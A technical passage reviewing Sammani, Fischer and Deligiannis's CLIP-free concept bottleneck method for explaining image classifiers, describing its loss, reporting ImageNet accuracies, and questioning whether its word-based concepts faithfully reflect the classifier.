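Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) avoid CLIP in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*. They argue that if CLIP supplies the concept scores, a user interprets the classifier through CLIP's measure of similarity and might almost as well have replaced it with a CLIP-based model. They also object that a plain map into CLIP space ignores the classifier's output probabilities. They warn that CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to classify a picture by the writing in it, could spread to the classifier. An affine map could transfer that bias only to the extent that the source features encode the writing.

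Their method keeps the classifier frozen and adds a frozen sentence encoder trained only on text. A small non-linear network maps the image features f to a vector f̃ in the sentence encoder's space. Let uᵢ be the vector for "an image of a {class i}", let sᵢ be its cosine similarity with f̃, and let oᵢ be the probability that the original classifier gives to class i. Training minimises

−Σᵢ oᵢ log( exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ).

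This is a cross-entropy loss, but the targets are the classifier's own probabilities instead of true labels. The fit therefore reproduces the classifier's mistakes, which is desirable in an explanation. Across 40 classifiers, the new versions were on average about 0.2 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the originals. For a ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.8%.

To get a concept bottleneck, Sammani and colleagues compare f̃ with the vectors of 20,000 common English words, leaving out words too close to the class names. The weight from a word to a class is the similarity of their text vectors, so this step needs no training. With C as the matrix of word vectors and U as the matrix of class vectors, the class scores are

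f̃ CᵀC Uᵀ.

A ResNet-50 reached 73.9% on ImageNet this way. Earlier bottleneck models based on a CLIP ResNet-50 trained their last layer on labels, and the best of them reached 72.9%.

As with RIVAL10, the accuracy does not show that the names are correct. Sammani and colleagues note that if CᵀC were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the classifier without a bottleneck. Twenty thousand random vectors, spread evenly over all directions, would make CᵀC nearly a multiple of the identity, so they would give almost the same accuracy even with meaningless words attached.

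The concept scores also contain less information about the image than they seem to. Vectors from the sentence encoder, MiniLM, normally have 384 entries, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the class vectors span that space, every word's vector is a weighted sum of class vectors, and its score is the same weighted sum of the image's similarities to the class names. Two pictures with the same class similarities then get the same score for "fins", whether or not any fins are visible. The sentence encoder determines which words go with the classes that the classifier matches to a picture.

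This makes some of the explanations hard to interpret. For one picture of a dumbbell, the strongest concept was "lift arm on the side". Sammani and colleagues treat this as a bias the classifier learned, since most training pictures of dumbbells show someone lifting one. Other research has documented that bias, so they may be right. But the concept could also come from the sentence encoder, which would associate dumbbells with lifting arms even if the classifier's training pictures contained no arms.
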